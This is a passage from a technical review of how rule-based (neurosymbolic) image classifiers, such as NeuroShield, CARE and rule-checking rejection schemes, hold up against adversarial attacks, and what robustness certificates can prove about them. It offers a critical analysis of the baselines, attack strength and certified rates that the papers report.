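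A later model, ROCK, does use explicit knowledge about parts. According to the survey *Improving deep learning with prior knowledge and cognitive models* (2024), ROCK scores each part separately, then uses commonsense rules to check whether the parts fit together. Its developers reported that it was much more robust than conventional defences. But *PartImageNet++ Dataset* (2026) warns that ROCK contains a step without a usable gradient, which may have made it look more robust than it is.

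According to the same work, researchers had tested ROCK and the earlier part-based models only on small datasets suited to recognising parts. To allow larger tests, *PartImageNet++ Dataset* provides part labels for all 1,000 categories of ImageNet-1K, a standard collection of photographs.

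## Do rules used in training or to reject inputs withstand attack?

Rules used only in training have given little protection on their own. NeuroShield, the main recent example, reports large gains when it combines rules with adversarial training, in which a network learns from attacked images. But some of its baselines failed, and its tests used only two simple attacks. Rules that reject inputs catch many attacks that change one label without changing related labels, but far fewer attacks that change the labels together.

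### NeuroShield's penalty for broken rules

Shafiee Sarvestani and colleagues trained NeuroShield to recognise 43 types of German traffic sign. A ResNet18 backbone turns each image into a list of 512 numbers. From these numbers, one output stage, or head, predicts the sign, and several small heads predict attributes such as shape, colour and type of icon. A fixed table lists the attributes of each sign, for example that a stop sign is red and octagonal.

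The simplest penalty treats each entry in the table as an "if A, then B" rule. Write $p_A$ for the probability of the predicted sign and $p_B$ for that of the attribute it should have. Leaving out a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, the truth value of the rule and the penalty are

$$T(A\Rightarrow B)=\min\Big(1,\ \frac{p_B}{p_A}\Big),\qquad L=-\log T$$

If the network gives "stop" a probability of 0.9 and "octagon" 0.3, the truth value is 0.33 and the penalty is 1.10. If it instead gives "stop" a probability of 0.2, there is no penalty.

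In early experiments this version did little for robustness, so Shafiee Sarvestani and colleagues replaced it with one that checks all the attributes of a sign together:

$$L_{\text{joint}}=-\log\min\Big(1,\ \frac{\prod_j p_j^{\,w_j}}{p_{\text{cls}}}\Big)$$

Here $p_{\text{cls}}$ is the probability of the sign, $p_j$ that of attribute $j$, and $w_j$ a weight that grows if the network predicts the attribute poorly. Suppose all the weights are 1 and the network gives "stop" 0.9, "octagon" 0.8, "red" 0.9 and the category "priority sign" 0.95. The product of the attribute probabilities is 0.684, which is 76% of 0.9, so the penalty is 0.27. If an attack lowers "octagon" to 0.2 and changes nothing else, the penalty rises to 1.66.

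A third term, which the paper calls a semantic loss, spreads the target over all signs with the same listed attributes. For a speed limit of 30, the target might give each of the eight speed limits a probability of one eighth. Training minimises the usual classification loss plus weighted versions of the joint penalty and the semantic loss, on both clean and attacked images.

### Logic, extra labels or softer targets?

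The joint penalty is closer to ordinary training on attribute labels than its name suggests. When the network predicts the right sign and the penalty is above zero, the logarithm splits the formula into

$$L_{\text{joint}}=\sum_j w_j(-\log p_j)\;-\;(-\log p_{\text{cls}})$$

The first part is the standard cross-entropy loss for predicting the attributes. The second subtracts the cross-entropy loss for the sign. In the attacked example, the attribute losses add up to 1.77 and the sign's loss is 0.11, so the difference is again 1.66. A network with the same heads, trained on plain attribute labels without any logic, would receive much the same training signal.

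The attribute labels also add no information about individual images, because the table assigns the same attributes to every stop sign. The network can learn from them only which kinds of sign share attributes. The part-based model of Sitawarin and colleagues, by contrast, learned from labels showing where the parts were in each image.

The paper defines $p_{\text{cls}}$ in the formula as the network's confidence in the sign it predicts, even if that prediction is wrong. If an attack makes the network classify a stop sign as "yield", the network can reduce the penalty by also predicting a triangle, which is consistent with the wrong sign. The rule therefore doesn't push the network towards the right answer, though the classification loss still does.

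The third term works like label smoothing, a common training method that replaces a target of 100% for the correct class with a slightly lower one. If the loss consisted only of the classification loss and this term with a weight of 0.5, the best prediction for a speed limit of 30 would be 71% for the correct sign and about 4% for each of the other seven limits. Softer targets can change how well a gradient-based attack works, regardless of what the groups represent. For a sign with a unique set of attributes, the group has one member and the term repeats the classification loss.

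Shafiee Sarvestani and colleagues did not test the terms separately, so their results can't show which one matters. Three further networks, with the same backbone and adversarial training, would help:

| Network | What an equally large gain would suggest |
|---|---|
| Attribute heads trained with plain cross-entropy | Attribute labels are enough |
| Attributes shuffled among the signs | The meaning of the rules doesn't matter |
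| Soft targets over random groups of signs | Smoothing is enough |

### The reported gains

The attacks were the single-step fast gradient sign method (FGSM) and PGD, both with an $L_\infty$ budget of 8/255, or about 0.03. The last column is the relative loss, calculated from the clean accuracy and the accuracy under PGD.

| Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under FGSM | Accuracy under PGD | ASR of PGD |
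|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 98.7% | 36.7% | 25.5% | 74% |
| Rules only | 97.9% | 38.3% | 19.9% | 80% |
| FGSM images | 96.5% | 45.0% | 35.0% | 64% |
| FGSM and clean images | 96.4% | 46.7% | 34.1% | 65% |
| FGSM and clean images, with rules | 98.2% | 63.1% | 42.7% | 57% |
| PGD images | 4.5% | 43.6% | 38.7% | Negative |
| PGD and clean images | 7.0% | 44.3% | 39.7% | Negative |
| PGD and clean images, with rules | 98.5% | 65.8% | 56.0% | 43% |

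The two headline results are accuracy gains of 18.1 points under FGSM (63.1% compared with 45.0%) and 17.35 points under PGD (56.0% compared with 38.65%). Without adversarial training, the rules raised accuracy by 1.6 points under FGSM and lowered it by 5.6 points under PGD. Shafiee Sarvestani and colleagues accept that symbolic logic alone is not enough.

The gain under PGD is measured against a baseline that failed on clean images. This network, trained on PGD images, recognised only 4.5% of clean signs but 38.7% of attacked ones. An attacker can leave an image unaltered, so a classifier's accuracy against the best attack within a budget cannot exceed its clean accuracy, which for this baseline is 4.5%. The network may have learned to recognise patterns in the perturbations, which the attack computes from the correct label. The paper suggests that strong adversarial signals distorted how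 the network represents clean images.

The baselines trained with FGSM did learn the task, so they allow a better comparison. One of them trains on clean and attacked images together, as NeuroShield does, and reaches 46.7% under FGSM and 34.1% under PGD. The rules add 16.4 points to this baseline under FGSM but only 8.6 under PGD, the stronger attack. The gain under PGD is still sizeable, but the paper doesn't report how much it varies between training runs.

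NeuroShield was trained from scratch for only 10 epochs, or passes through the data. Shafiee Sarvestani and colleagues present this as an advantage over a competing transformer, LNL-MoEx, which took 100. But a short schedule may favour NeuroShield over plain adversarial training if the additional heads help the backbone learn faster. Training both until their accuracy under attack stops improving would show whether it does. The larger version of LNL-MoEx was still more accurate than NeuroShield, with 77.8% under FGSM and 59.4% under PGD, although it also used data augmentation.

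The paper doesn't report the number or size of the PGD steps, and it doesn't test AutoAttack, query-based attacks or attacks transferred from another network. One of its results suggests that the attacks were weak. A version of NeuroShield trained with FGSM at a budget of 0.5 had an accuracy of 74% under FGSM and 25% under PGD. If the test used the same budget, on pixels scaled from 0 to 1, an attacker could turn every image into the same uniform grey. No classifier could then do better than always naming the most common sign, which makes up about 6% of the dataset. Accuracies of 74% and 25% would therefore mean that both attacks missed many changes that fool the network.

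The paper's introduction describes a symbolic module that filters out contradictory predictions, but in the method the rules act only through the training losses, and the sign head gives the answer. An attacker can therefore ignore the attribute heads. If an attacked stop sign is classified as "yield" while the shape head still predicts an octagon, nothing corrects or rejects the answer.

*A neurosymbolic Approach with Epistemic Deep Learning for Hierarchical Image Classification* (2026) cites earlier warnings about "shortcut satisfaction", in which a network meets a constraint without learning what the constraint is meant to express. NeuroShield's joint penalty also allows this, because the network can reduce the penalty by lowering its confidence in the sign instead of raising its confidence in the attributes.

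### Rejecting predictions that break a rule

Rules can have a more direct effect if the classifier checks them at test time. *Domain Knowledge Alleviates Adversarial Attacks in Multi-Label Classifiers* (Melacci, Ciravegna and colleagues, 2022) tested this on networks that assign several labels to an image, predicting each one separately. For example, a picture of a cat should be labeled both "cat" and "animal".

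Their method turns every rule into a penalty. With $f_v$, $f_z$ and $f_u$ for the predicted probabilities of three labels, the rule "if $v$ and $z$, then $u$" has the penalty

$$f_v\,f_z\,(1-f_u)$$

which is large only if the network predicts $v$ and $z$ but not $u$. The classifier adds up the weighted penalties of all the rules and rejects the image if the total exceeds a threshold. Melacci and colleagues set the threshold so that the classifier rejected about 10% of ordinary validation images. They could also use the same penalties during training.

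They illustrate the idea with four labels and four rules: a cat is an animal, a motorbike is a vehicle, a vehicle is not an animal, and every image has at least one of the labels. The table applies these rules to invented predictions for a photo of a motorbike, with each rule weighted equally.

| Prediction | Cat | Animal | Motorbike | Vehicle | Total penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean photo | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.28 |
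| Attack swaps "motorbike" for "cat" | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.92 |
| Attack changes all four labels | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.28 |

With a threshold of 0.5, the classifier rejects the first attack because describing a cat as not an animal breaks a rule. The second attack produces an ordinary description of a cat with the same penalty as the clean photo, so no threshold can reject one and accept the other.

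The first three rules have the form "if A, then B", which holds whenever A is false, so an attacker could satisfy them by suppressing every label. Doing so would break the last rule, which requires at least one label. Melacci and colleagues therefore recommend giving more weight to rules that require some label to be present.

### Attackers with and without the rules

The experiments used ResNet-50 networks pretrained on a large photo collection. The two datasets in the table are Animals, which has seven species and 26 properties such as "has hooves" and "flies", and CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes in 20 broader groups. The budgets limit the overall size ($L_2$ norm) of the change to 0.5 for Animals and 0.03 for CIFAR-100.

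Melacci and colleagues designed their own attack for images with several labels. An attacker without access to the classifier prepares the images on a substitute network and ignores the rules. An attacker with full access adds the rule penalty to the attack's objective to find a wrong answer that also passes the check. Rejected images count as correct in the last two columns but as errors in the column for clean images.

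| Dataset | Use of rules | Clean images | Under attack, no access | Under attack, full access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animals | None | 98.6% | 51.2% | 25.6% |
| Animals | Training | 99.1% | 76.7% | 31.7% |
| Animals | Rejection | 92.7% | 88.9% | 39.3% |
| Animals | Both | 93.2% | 98.3% | 60.7% |
| CIFAR-100 | None | 59.4% | 48.4% | 29.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | Training | 60.0% | 51.6% | 31.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | Rejection | 57.4% | 55.1% | 31.1% |
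| CIFAR-100 | Both | 56.7% | 60.2% | 37.6% |

On Animals, the classifier that used the rules for both training and rejection withstood attack on 98.3% of the images when the attacker had no access, but on only 60.7% when the attacker had full access. This drop isn't due to knowledge of the rules alone, because the attacker with full access also has the network's weights. Without rejection, the same change in access caused a larger drop, from 76.7% to 31.7%. Comparing attacks with full access to the weights, with and without the rule penalty, would show how much an attacker gains from knowing the rules.

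Counting rejections as correct inflates the score under attack, since a classifier that rejected every image would score 100%. On CIFAR-100, the classifier that used rules both in training and to reject inputs scored 67.0% under Square Attack, 10 points above its score on clean images. A rejection may do no harm if, for example, a driver can read the sign that the car couldn't, but it is enough for an attacker who only wants to stop the system from working.

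Melacci and colleagues also compared their check with Neural Rejection, which rejects images that are unlike the training data and uses no rules. For the network trained without rules on Animals, the full-access attack left 39.3% correct or rejected with the rule check and 37.3% with Neural Rejection. Neural Rejection hardly affected the score on clean images (98.6%), while the rule check reduced it to 92.7%. A fairer comparison would set both thresholds to reject the same share of clean images. The researchers did not combine Neural Rejection with rule-based training, so no Neural Rejection result is directly comparable to the rule check's best result.

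### Attacks that pass the check without knowing the rules

An attacker may not need the rules. Melacci and colleagues also ran the four attacks in AutoAttack, all of which ignore the rules. The table gives the results on Animals for the network trained with rules. Every attack in the table has access to the network's weights except Square Attack, which uses only the outputs.

| Attack | Uses the rules | Correct, no rejection | Correct or rejected |
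|---|---|---|---|
| Melacci and colleagues' attack | Yes | 31.7% | 60.7% |
| Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | No | 51.1% | 66.6% |
| Auto-PGD, chosen wrong class | No | 18.0% | 97.3% |
| FAB | No | 29.5% | 99.8% |
| Square Attack | No | 97.7% | 99.9% |

The rule check stopped FAB almost completely, because FAB searches for the smallest change to the input that causes a mistake, and nothing in that search makes the other labels change along with the species. Auto-PGD with cross-entropy keeps increasing the error within the limit on input changes. According to Melacci and colleagues, it produced confident mistakes in which the labels changed together and still satisfied the rules.

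On a second network, in which only the last layer had been retrained, this attack was more successful than the one that used the rules, leaving 47.8% of images correct or rejected compared with 56.8%. Melacci and colleagues' rule-based attack used a simpler search, so adding the rule penalty to Auto-PGD would probably lower that percentage further, but they did not report such a test.

The same table shows why the benefit of rule-based training should be measured with several attacks. Without rejection, the training raised accuracy from 21.9% to 51.1% under Auto-PGD with cross-entropy, but only from 12.9% to 18.0% under the version that targets a chosen class. An attacker would pick the stronger version, so the real gain is about five points at most.

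### When a wrong description breaks no rule

How much an attacker must change depends on the rules. The CIFAR-100 rules state only which group each class belongs to. Sharks and trout are both fish, so an attack that changes the predicted class from shark to trout can leave the predicted group as "fish" and satisfy every rule. Melacci and colleagues found that the classes and groups predicted for altered images often matched, and that checking the rules helped less on CIFAR-100 than on Animals.

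The rules for Animals are more detailed, but most only infer the animal from its features. Under one rule, a bird that flies well is an albatross. Under another, a flightless black bird with long legs and a long neck is an ostrich. Neither rule specifies which features an ostrich must have. To change an albatross into an ostrich without breaking any rules, an attacker therefore has to remove "good flier" but can leave "flies" in place and need not add a long neck.

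In an example from Melacci and colleagues, an attack that ignores the rules changes the classifier's label from "albatross" to "ostrich", but the penalty rises above the rejection threshold. When the attack accounts for the rules, the penalty rises at first, then falls below the threshold as the attack continues, and the classifier accepts the image. The change to the image is almost invisible in both cases.

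Adding rules helped only against the attacker without access. When Melacci and colleagues removed the rules about birds, mammals or both, the check caught fewer of that attacker's images, but there was no clear trend for the attacker with full access. On the German traffic signs, even a complete description of each sign would leave gaps, because some signs differ in only one attribute.

Rejecting inputs that break the rules also conflicts with how NeuroShield is trained. The check works if predictions on attacked images break rules that predictions on ordinary images obey, so Melacci and colleagues enforced the rules in training only on ordinary images. NeuroShield enforces them on attacked images too. If this succeeded completely, predictions on attacked images would follow the rules even when they were wrong, and a rule check could not detect the errors.

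Writing good rules takes knowledge of the application. The survey *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (2024) calls checks based on such knowledge notably effective, but notes that they don't carry over to other tasks and may be impossible to write for some.

*Adversarially Robust Abductive Fusion of Pre-trained Transformer-based Perception Models* (2026) avoids most of this work. It combines the predictions of several networks, each with rules that flag its likely errors based on an error probability that the system learns from data. The only handwritten rule is that one object can't have two conflicting labels. This rule transfers easily to new tasks, but it only detects disagreement between networks. If an attack makes all the networks give the same wrong label, detection depends entirely on the learned error estimates.

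### Searching for illogical outputs

Developers can look for images that break a rule and train on them before an attack occurs. *Attack logics, not outputs* (Dankworth and Schwalbe, 2025) proposes this for networks that predict only a class. The method first attaches a simple linear classifier for each concept, such as "red" or "octagonal", to one of the network's hidden layers. Each classifier learns from a small set of labelled images while the network's weights stay fixed.

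An ordinary attack tries to make the network stop predicting "stop sign". Dankworth and Schwalbe's attack tries to make the whole rule "if red and octagonal, then stop sign" false. With multiplication for "and", the truth value of the rule is

$$1-p_{\text{red}}\,p_{\text{oct}}\,(1-p_{\text{stop}})$$

This formula is differentiable, so standard methods such as PGD can minimise it. The probabilities below are invented.

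| Image | Red | Octagonal | Stop sign | Truth of the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.96 |
| Attack hides the colour and the sign | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.91 |
| Attack hides only the sign | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.23 |

Both attacks fool the network, but only the second makes it break the rule. In the first, the network no longer recognises red, so its failure to recognise the stop sign is consistent with the rule. Dankworth and Schwalbe expect images of the second kind to be rarer and more useful for training. The method can also find mistakes that ordinary attacks can't. For example, with the rule "if not octagonal, then not a stop sign", it can produce an image that the network still correctly classifies as a stop sign but no longer recognises as octagonal.

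They prove that any output that breaks such a rule would also count as a success for an ordinary attack. For example, any change that hides the stop sign while keeping "red" and "octagonal" also hides the stop sign, so the smallest change that breaks the rule can't be smaller than the smallest change that works for an ordinary attack. A network could therefore resist attacks that try to break its rules and still be easy to fool with ordinary ones.

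The added concept classifiers are another weak point. The network doesn't use their outputs to choose a class, so an attack might fool only the classifier for "octagonal" and reveal nothing about how the network recognises signs. Dankworth and Schwalbe acknowledge that the concept predictions are noisy and probably easier to attack than the logic. They also warn that retraining the network could break these classifiers.

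The 2025 paper is a position paper with planned experiments but no results. A follow-up with the same main title, *Attack logics, not outputs* (2026), tests the proposal on handwritten digits and German traffic signs. It retrains networks on equal numbers of clean and attacked images and compares several ways of producing the attacked ones. Dankworth and Schwalbe expect such retraining to improve robustness. The most useful test of this would use a strong attack that none of the networks had seen in training.

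Under the follow-up's rules for digits, a 6 and a 9 both imply a curve and a circle. An attack that turns a 6 into a 9 can therefore leave both concepts in place and break none of the rules, so a search for illogical outputs would miss it.

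## What robustness can be proved for a neurosymbolic classifier?

A certificate is a proof that no change within a stated size limit can alter a classifier's answer on a given input. Researchers have produced certificates for neurosymbolic classifiers, but those based on the exact symbolic rules cover only very small changes to an image. The largest certified improvements over ordinary networks come from a system that replaces the rules with a second trained network, so the rules may not account for all of the improvement.

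A better attack might succeed where one has failed, so accuracy under attack is an upper bound on true robustness, the share of inputs that a classifier gets right whatever the attacker does within the budget. Gradient masking can inflate this upper bound. The share of inputs that a verifier certifies is a lower bound, because the proof method may fail on images that no attack within the budget could get misclassified. Gradient masking can't inflate the certified share. If PGD leaves 800 of 1,000 images correct and a verifier certifies 600, the true number is between 600 and 800.

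### Passing intervals through the rules

Manginas, Manginas and colleagues (2025), in *A Scalable Approach to Probabilistic Neuro-Symbolic Verification*, certify classifiers that compile their rules into a circuit, as DeepProbLog does. Their method starts with an interval for every pixel, from its value minus $\varepsilon$ to its value plus $\varepsilon$, and calculates how low and how high each number in the network could then go. This is interval bound propagation. The network's outputs become intervals for the concept probabilities, which continue through the circuit by three rules:

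$$[a,b]+[c,d]=[a+c,\,b+d],\qquad [a,b]\times[c,d]=[ac,\,bd],\qquad 1-[a,b]=[1-b,\,1-a]$$

The product rule has this simple form because probabilities are never negative. If the lowest possible probability of the right answer exceeds the highest possible probability of every other answer, the image has a certificate.

In the two-digit example with only the digits 0, 1 and 2, the first image shows a 0 and the second a 1. Suppose a small budget keeps the probability of each correct digit between 0.80 and 0.90 and that of each wrong digit between 0.05 and 0.10. A larger budget widens these ranges to 0.70–0.90 and 0.05–0.25.

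| Sum | Small budget | Larger budget |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.04–0.09 | 0.04–0.23 |
| 1 (correct) | 0.64–0.82 | 0.49–0.87 |
| 2 | 0.08–0.19 | 0.07–0.51 |
| 3 | 0.04–0.10 | 0.04–0.29 |
| 4 | 0.00–0.01 | 0.00–0.06 |

With the small budget, the right answer has a probability of at least 0.64 and no other sum can exceed 0.19, so the proof succeeds. With the larger budget, the proof fails because the lower bound for the right answer is 0.49 and the upper bound for another sum is 0.51.

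### Why a proof can fail when no attack exists

The failure in the last column is a false alarm that arises because interval arithmetic treats each probability as if it could vary independently of the others. For the probability of a sum of 2 to reach 0.51, the first image would need probabilities of 0.90, 0.25 and 0.25 for its three digits, which add up to 1.4. If each image's probabilities have to add up to 1, the probability of a sum of 2 can't exceed 0.35, and the answer is safe.

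The same thing happens when a concept appears several times in a formula. Manginas and colleagues use the example of a car that must brake if there is a red light or a car in front, and must either brake or accelerate but not both. Write $b$ for the probability of braking and $c$ for the probability that the road is clear. The car obeys the rules with probability

$$c\,(1-b)+b$$

If the road is certainly clear, $c=1$ and the result is 1 for any value of $b$. But if $b$ lies between 0.6 and 0.9, interval arithmetic gives a range of 0.7 to 1.3, because it uses one value of $b$ in the first term and another in the second. Rewriting the formula as $1-(1-b)(1-c)$, in which $b$ appears only once, removes the error. Repeating a variable doesn't cause this error in a formula that only adds and multiplies probabilities, because raising any of them never lowers the result.

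A slower alternative is to search for the exact extremes. In formulas of this kind, the extremes always occur with every probability at one end of its interval, so a search may have to check up to $2^n$ combinations for $n$ probabilities. Five digits have 50 probabilities, or about $10^{15}$ combinations in the worst case. Manginas and colleagues prove that the general problem is NP$^{\#P}$-hard, roughly a hard search in which every step is itself a hard counting problem. Compiling the rules does the counting once in advance but doesn't remove the search. As the paper describes it, this search also treats the intervals as independent, so it too would reject the example above.

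### Certified rates and running times

The digit experiment used a network that recognises single digits with 98% accuracy, followed by the rules of addition. Manginas and colleagues compared intervals alone with a hybrid method that uses the optimisation solver Gurobi for the rules. The table gives the share of all test sums with a certificate at a budget of 0.001. The last column gives the share calculated by assuming that each digit withstands the change independently with a probability of 95.2%, which follows from the two-digit result.

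| Digits | Intervals alone | With the solver | Predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 90.6% | 90.6% | (used for the fit) |
| 3 | 86.1% | 86.2% | 86.2% |
| 4 | 81.2% | 81.3% | 82.1% |
| 5 | 76.7% | 78.3% | 78.1% |

The certified share falls mainly because more digits have to withstand the change. The cruder arithmetic lowers it by at most 1.6 percentage points and is much faster. At a budget of 0.01, the solver finished no sums of five or six digits in 72 hours with up to 1,024 threads, while the method using only intervals finished every test on one thread. Marabou, an exact verifier for neural networks, took an average of 314 seconds per image to check the digit network without any rules.

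However, the budget of 0.001 is very small. If the pixels run from 0 to 1, it is a quarter of one grey level out of 255, so an attacker who saves the image in an ordinary 8-bit format can't make a change that small. The paper also reports running times at 0.01, but no certified rates. Richards and colleagues allowed a budget 30 times as large as 0.001, and PGD still destroyed only 4.5% of the two-digit answers of their neurosymbolic classifier with $k=3$. The comparison is rough because the networks differ, but it suggests that the proofs cover much smaller changes than attacks need to do much damage.

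The second experiment used 3,143 frames of dashcam video and the braking rules. One network detects red lights and stopped cars, and the other chooses whether to brake or accelerate. A frame has a certificate if the probability of obeying the rules stays above 0.5.

| Budget | Frames with a certificate |
|---|---|
| 0.00001 | 96.8% |
| 0.00005 | 92.7% |
| 0.0001 | 82.6% |
| 0.0005 | 6.2% |
| 0.001 | 0% |

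Each frame took about 0.09 seconds. The 0% doesn't show that attacks succeed at 0.001, because Manginas and colleagues ran no attacks and errors in the intervals grow from layer to layer. They expect certified training, which trains a network so that its bounds stay tight, to allow much larger perturbation budgets.

These certificates also cover only whether the outputs obey the rules, not whether the car drives correctly. Suppose the light is red, and an attack makes the networks give "red light" and "car in front" probabilities of 0.05 each and "accelerate" 0.95. The car drives through the red light, but the probability of obeying the rules, calculated from these outputs, is still 0.91.

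Both experiments compare ways of verifying a neurosymbolic classifier. Neither includes an ordinary network for the same task, so they can't show whether rules make a classifier easier to certify. Corallo and colleagues' 2026 review of research on neurosymbolic robustness cites this method for formal verification, alongside work on natural noise and shifts in the data.

### Proofs from random noise

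An older line of work obtains larger budgets from randomised smoothing. The classifier adds random noise to many copies of an image and gives the answer that occurs most often. If the noise has standard deviation $\sigma$, and the first and second most common answers have probabilities $p_A$ and $p_B$, no change with an overall size ($L_2$ norm) below

$$R=\frac{\sigma}{2}\big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)\big)$$

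can alter the answer. Here $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. With $\sigma=0.5$, $p_A=0.9$ and $p_B=0.1$, the radius $R$ is 0.64. A computer can only estimate these probabilities from samples, so the guarantee holds with a stated confidence, often 99.9%. It also applies only to the smoothed classifier, which has to process many noisy copies of every image.

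There are two ways to add rules. The first smooths each concept network separately. If a concept has an average probability $p$ under noise, changing the input by $r$ can move that average no further than $\Phi(\Phi^{-1}(p)\pm r/\sigma)$. For $p=0.9$, $\sigma=0.5$ and $r=0.25$, the range is 0.78 to 0.96. The next step is to bound the final answer using the ranges for all the concepts. *Improving Certified Robustness via Statistical Learning with Logical Reasoning* (Yang, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) derives such a bound for Markov logic networks, which attach a weight to each rule. The paper reports significantly better certified robustness than earlier methods. Its released code, *Sensing Reasoning Pipeline*, covers road signs, primates, printed words, handwritten digits with constructed rules, and stock news.

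A Markov logic network gives a set of true-or-false statements $t$ the probability

$$P(t)\propto\exp\Big(\sum_f w_f\,f(t)\Big)$$

where $f(t)$ is 1 if $t$ obeys rule $f$ and 0 if it doesn't. The concept predictions enter as additional weighted terms. For example, suppose an attack on a photo of a dolphin raises "panda" to 0.6, while a separate network still gives "furry" only 0.1. A rule that pandas are furry, with a weight of 2, lowers the probability of "panda" to 0.25.

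### CARE

The second way is to smooth the whole system at once. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2022) did this in *CARE* because exact calculation with a Markov logic network becomes too slow as the number of concepts grows. They trained a graph convolutional network, which passes information between concepts linked by a rule, to approximate the calculation. The approximation doesn't invalidate the smoothing proof, which holds regardless of how the system gets from the noisy image to the answer.

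The largest test used photographs of 50 animal species. One network predicts the species, others predict 85 attributes and 28 broader groups, and 1,590 rules connect them. The table gives certified accuracy with noise of $\sigma=1$. At radius 2, an attacker who spread the change evenly over the image could alter each colour value by about 1.3 levels out of 255.

| Classifier | Radius 0 | Radius 1 | Radius 2 |
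|---|---|---|---|
| Network trained on noisy images | 59.6% | 40.8% | 22.8% |
| Ensemble of six networks | 62.2% | 41.8% | 26.8% |
| Adversarial training | 57.2% | 45.4% | 34.0% |
| Consistency training | 54.0% | 44.0% | 36.0% |
| Network also trained on attributes | 51.6% | 45.0% | 34.0% |
| CARE | 87.0% | 78.2% | 61.8% |

The CARE row shows the best result from three versions at each radius. This makes little difference, since the version built on the first network in the table also reaches 61.0% at radius 2.

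Much of CARE's lead already exists at radius 0, where the only difficulty is the noise. The network with consistency training, which rewards giving the same answer under different noise, keeps 67% of its correct answers between radius 0 and radius 2, while CARE built on that network keeps 72%. CARE's main advantage over that network is that it recognises more noisy animals to begin with. CARE also loses far fewer of its correct answers as the radius grows than the network trained only on noisy images, which keeps 38%.

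The improvement varied widely between two other image datasets. On Word50, which contains images of 50 five-letter words, the system's certified accuracy at radius 0.5 was 73.6%, compared with 24.8% for the best baseline. Any two of the words differ in at least three positions, so the system can correct one misread letter. On 12 types of German road sign, certified accuracy at radius 0.4 rose only from 83.3% to 84.4%, or by about five of the 486 test images.

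On Word50, proofs and attacks together also narrow down the true robustness. At a budget of 0.8, one version of CARE had a certified accuracy of 43.6%. When Zhang and colleagues attacked the word and letter networks together, that version stayed correct on 74.2% of images, so its true robustness lies between these two figures. When they attacked only the network that reads whole words, CARE stayed correct on 84.2% of images, which made it look far more robust than it was.

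### Rules, extra models or extra labels?

CARE has more networks than its competitors, learns from more labels, and uses rules. Any of these differences could explain its lead on the animal photographs.

Extra networks alone explain little of CARE's higher certified accuracy. With $\sigma=0.5$, enlarging the ordinary ensemble from 3 to 30 networks raised certified accuracy at radius 1 from 46.4% to 48.2%. CARE reached 53.6% with 30 concept networks and 66.4% with all of them. Each concept network adds both labels and rules, so these results don't show how much each contributes.

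The extra labels matter more on some tasks. Zhang and colleagues also tested CARE on malicious PDF files, and they report in their introduction that it raised certified accuracy from 22.6% to 54.5% when an attacker can change seven features. A single network trained on the same extra labels, without rules, reached 53.8%. On the animal task, such a network did much worse than CARE, but it used the attributes only during training and ignored its attribute predictions when naming the species.

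A better control keeps all the concept networks and replaces the reasoning component with a linear classifier. With $\sigma=1$, its best version had a certified accuracy of 36.4% at radius 2, far below CARE's 61.8%. Zhang and colleagues conclude that logical reasoning is necessary. There are two reasons for doubt:

- The published results for one version of this control match those of the network also trained on attributes, digit for digit, at every radius and noise level. Two different classifiers would hardly do this, so one set of figures is probably a copying error.
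- At radius 0, that version scores 51.6%, while the species network alone scores 59.6%. The linear classifier receives the species network's output and could simply have repeated it, so a score eight points lower suggests poor training.

The replacement also removes more than the rules, because the graph network has two hidden layers and learns from the correct labels too. It may therefore combine the concept predictions better for reasons unrelated to logic. One test would be to keep the graph network and its labels but shuffle the attributes among the animals in the rules. If certified accuracy stayed the same, the content of the rules would not be the cause of the difference.

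### What a certificate leaves out

Any certificate assumes that the rules are correct. The braking rules mention red lights and cars but not pedestrians, so a frame can be certified even if the car accelerates towards a person.

A robustness proof also doesn't show that the concepts mean what their names suggest. For example, a classifier that only has to tell whether two digits differ can swap 0 and 1 and still answer correctly. A verifier could certify those answers despite this reasoning shortcut. The risk is low in the digit experiment by Manginas and colleagues because the network learned from labelled digits. Corallo and colleagues point out that an attacker could in theory exploit such shortcuts while the output still appears consistent with the rules.

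A certificate covers only the stated kind and size of change. Rotating a digit slightly, putting a sticker on a road sign, or adding a backdoor trigger such as a white square usually alters some pixels by far more than 0.001. A poisoned classifier could therefore have certificates for all its clean test images and still give the attacker's answer when the trigger is present, wherever the rules allow that answer.
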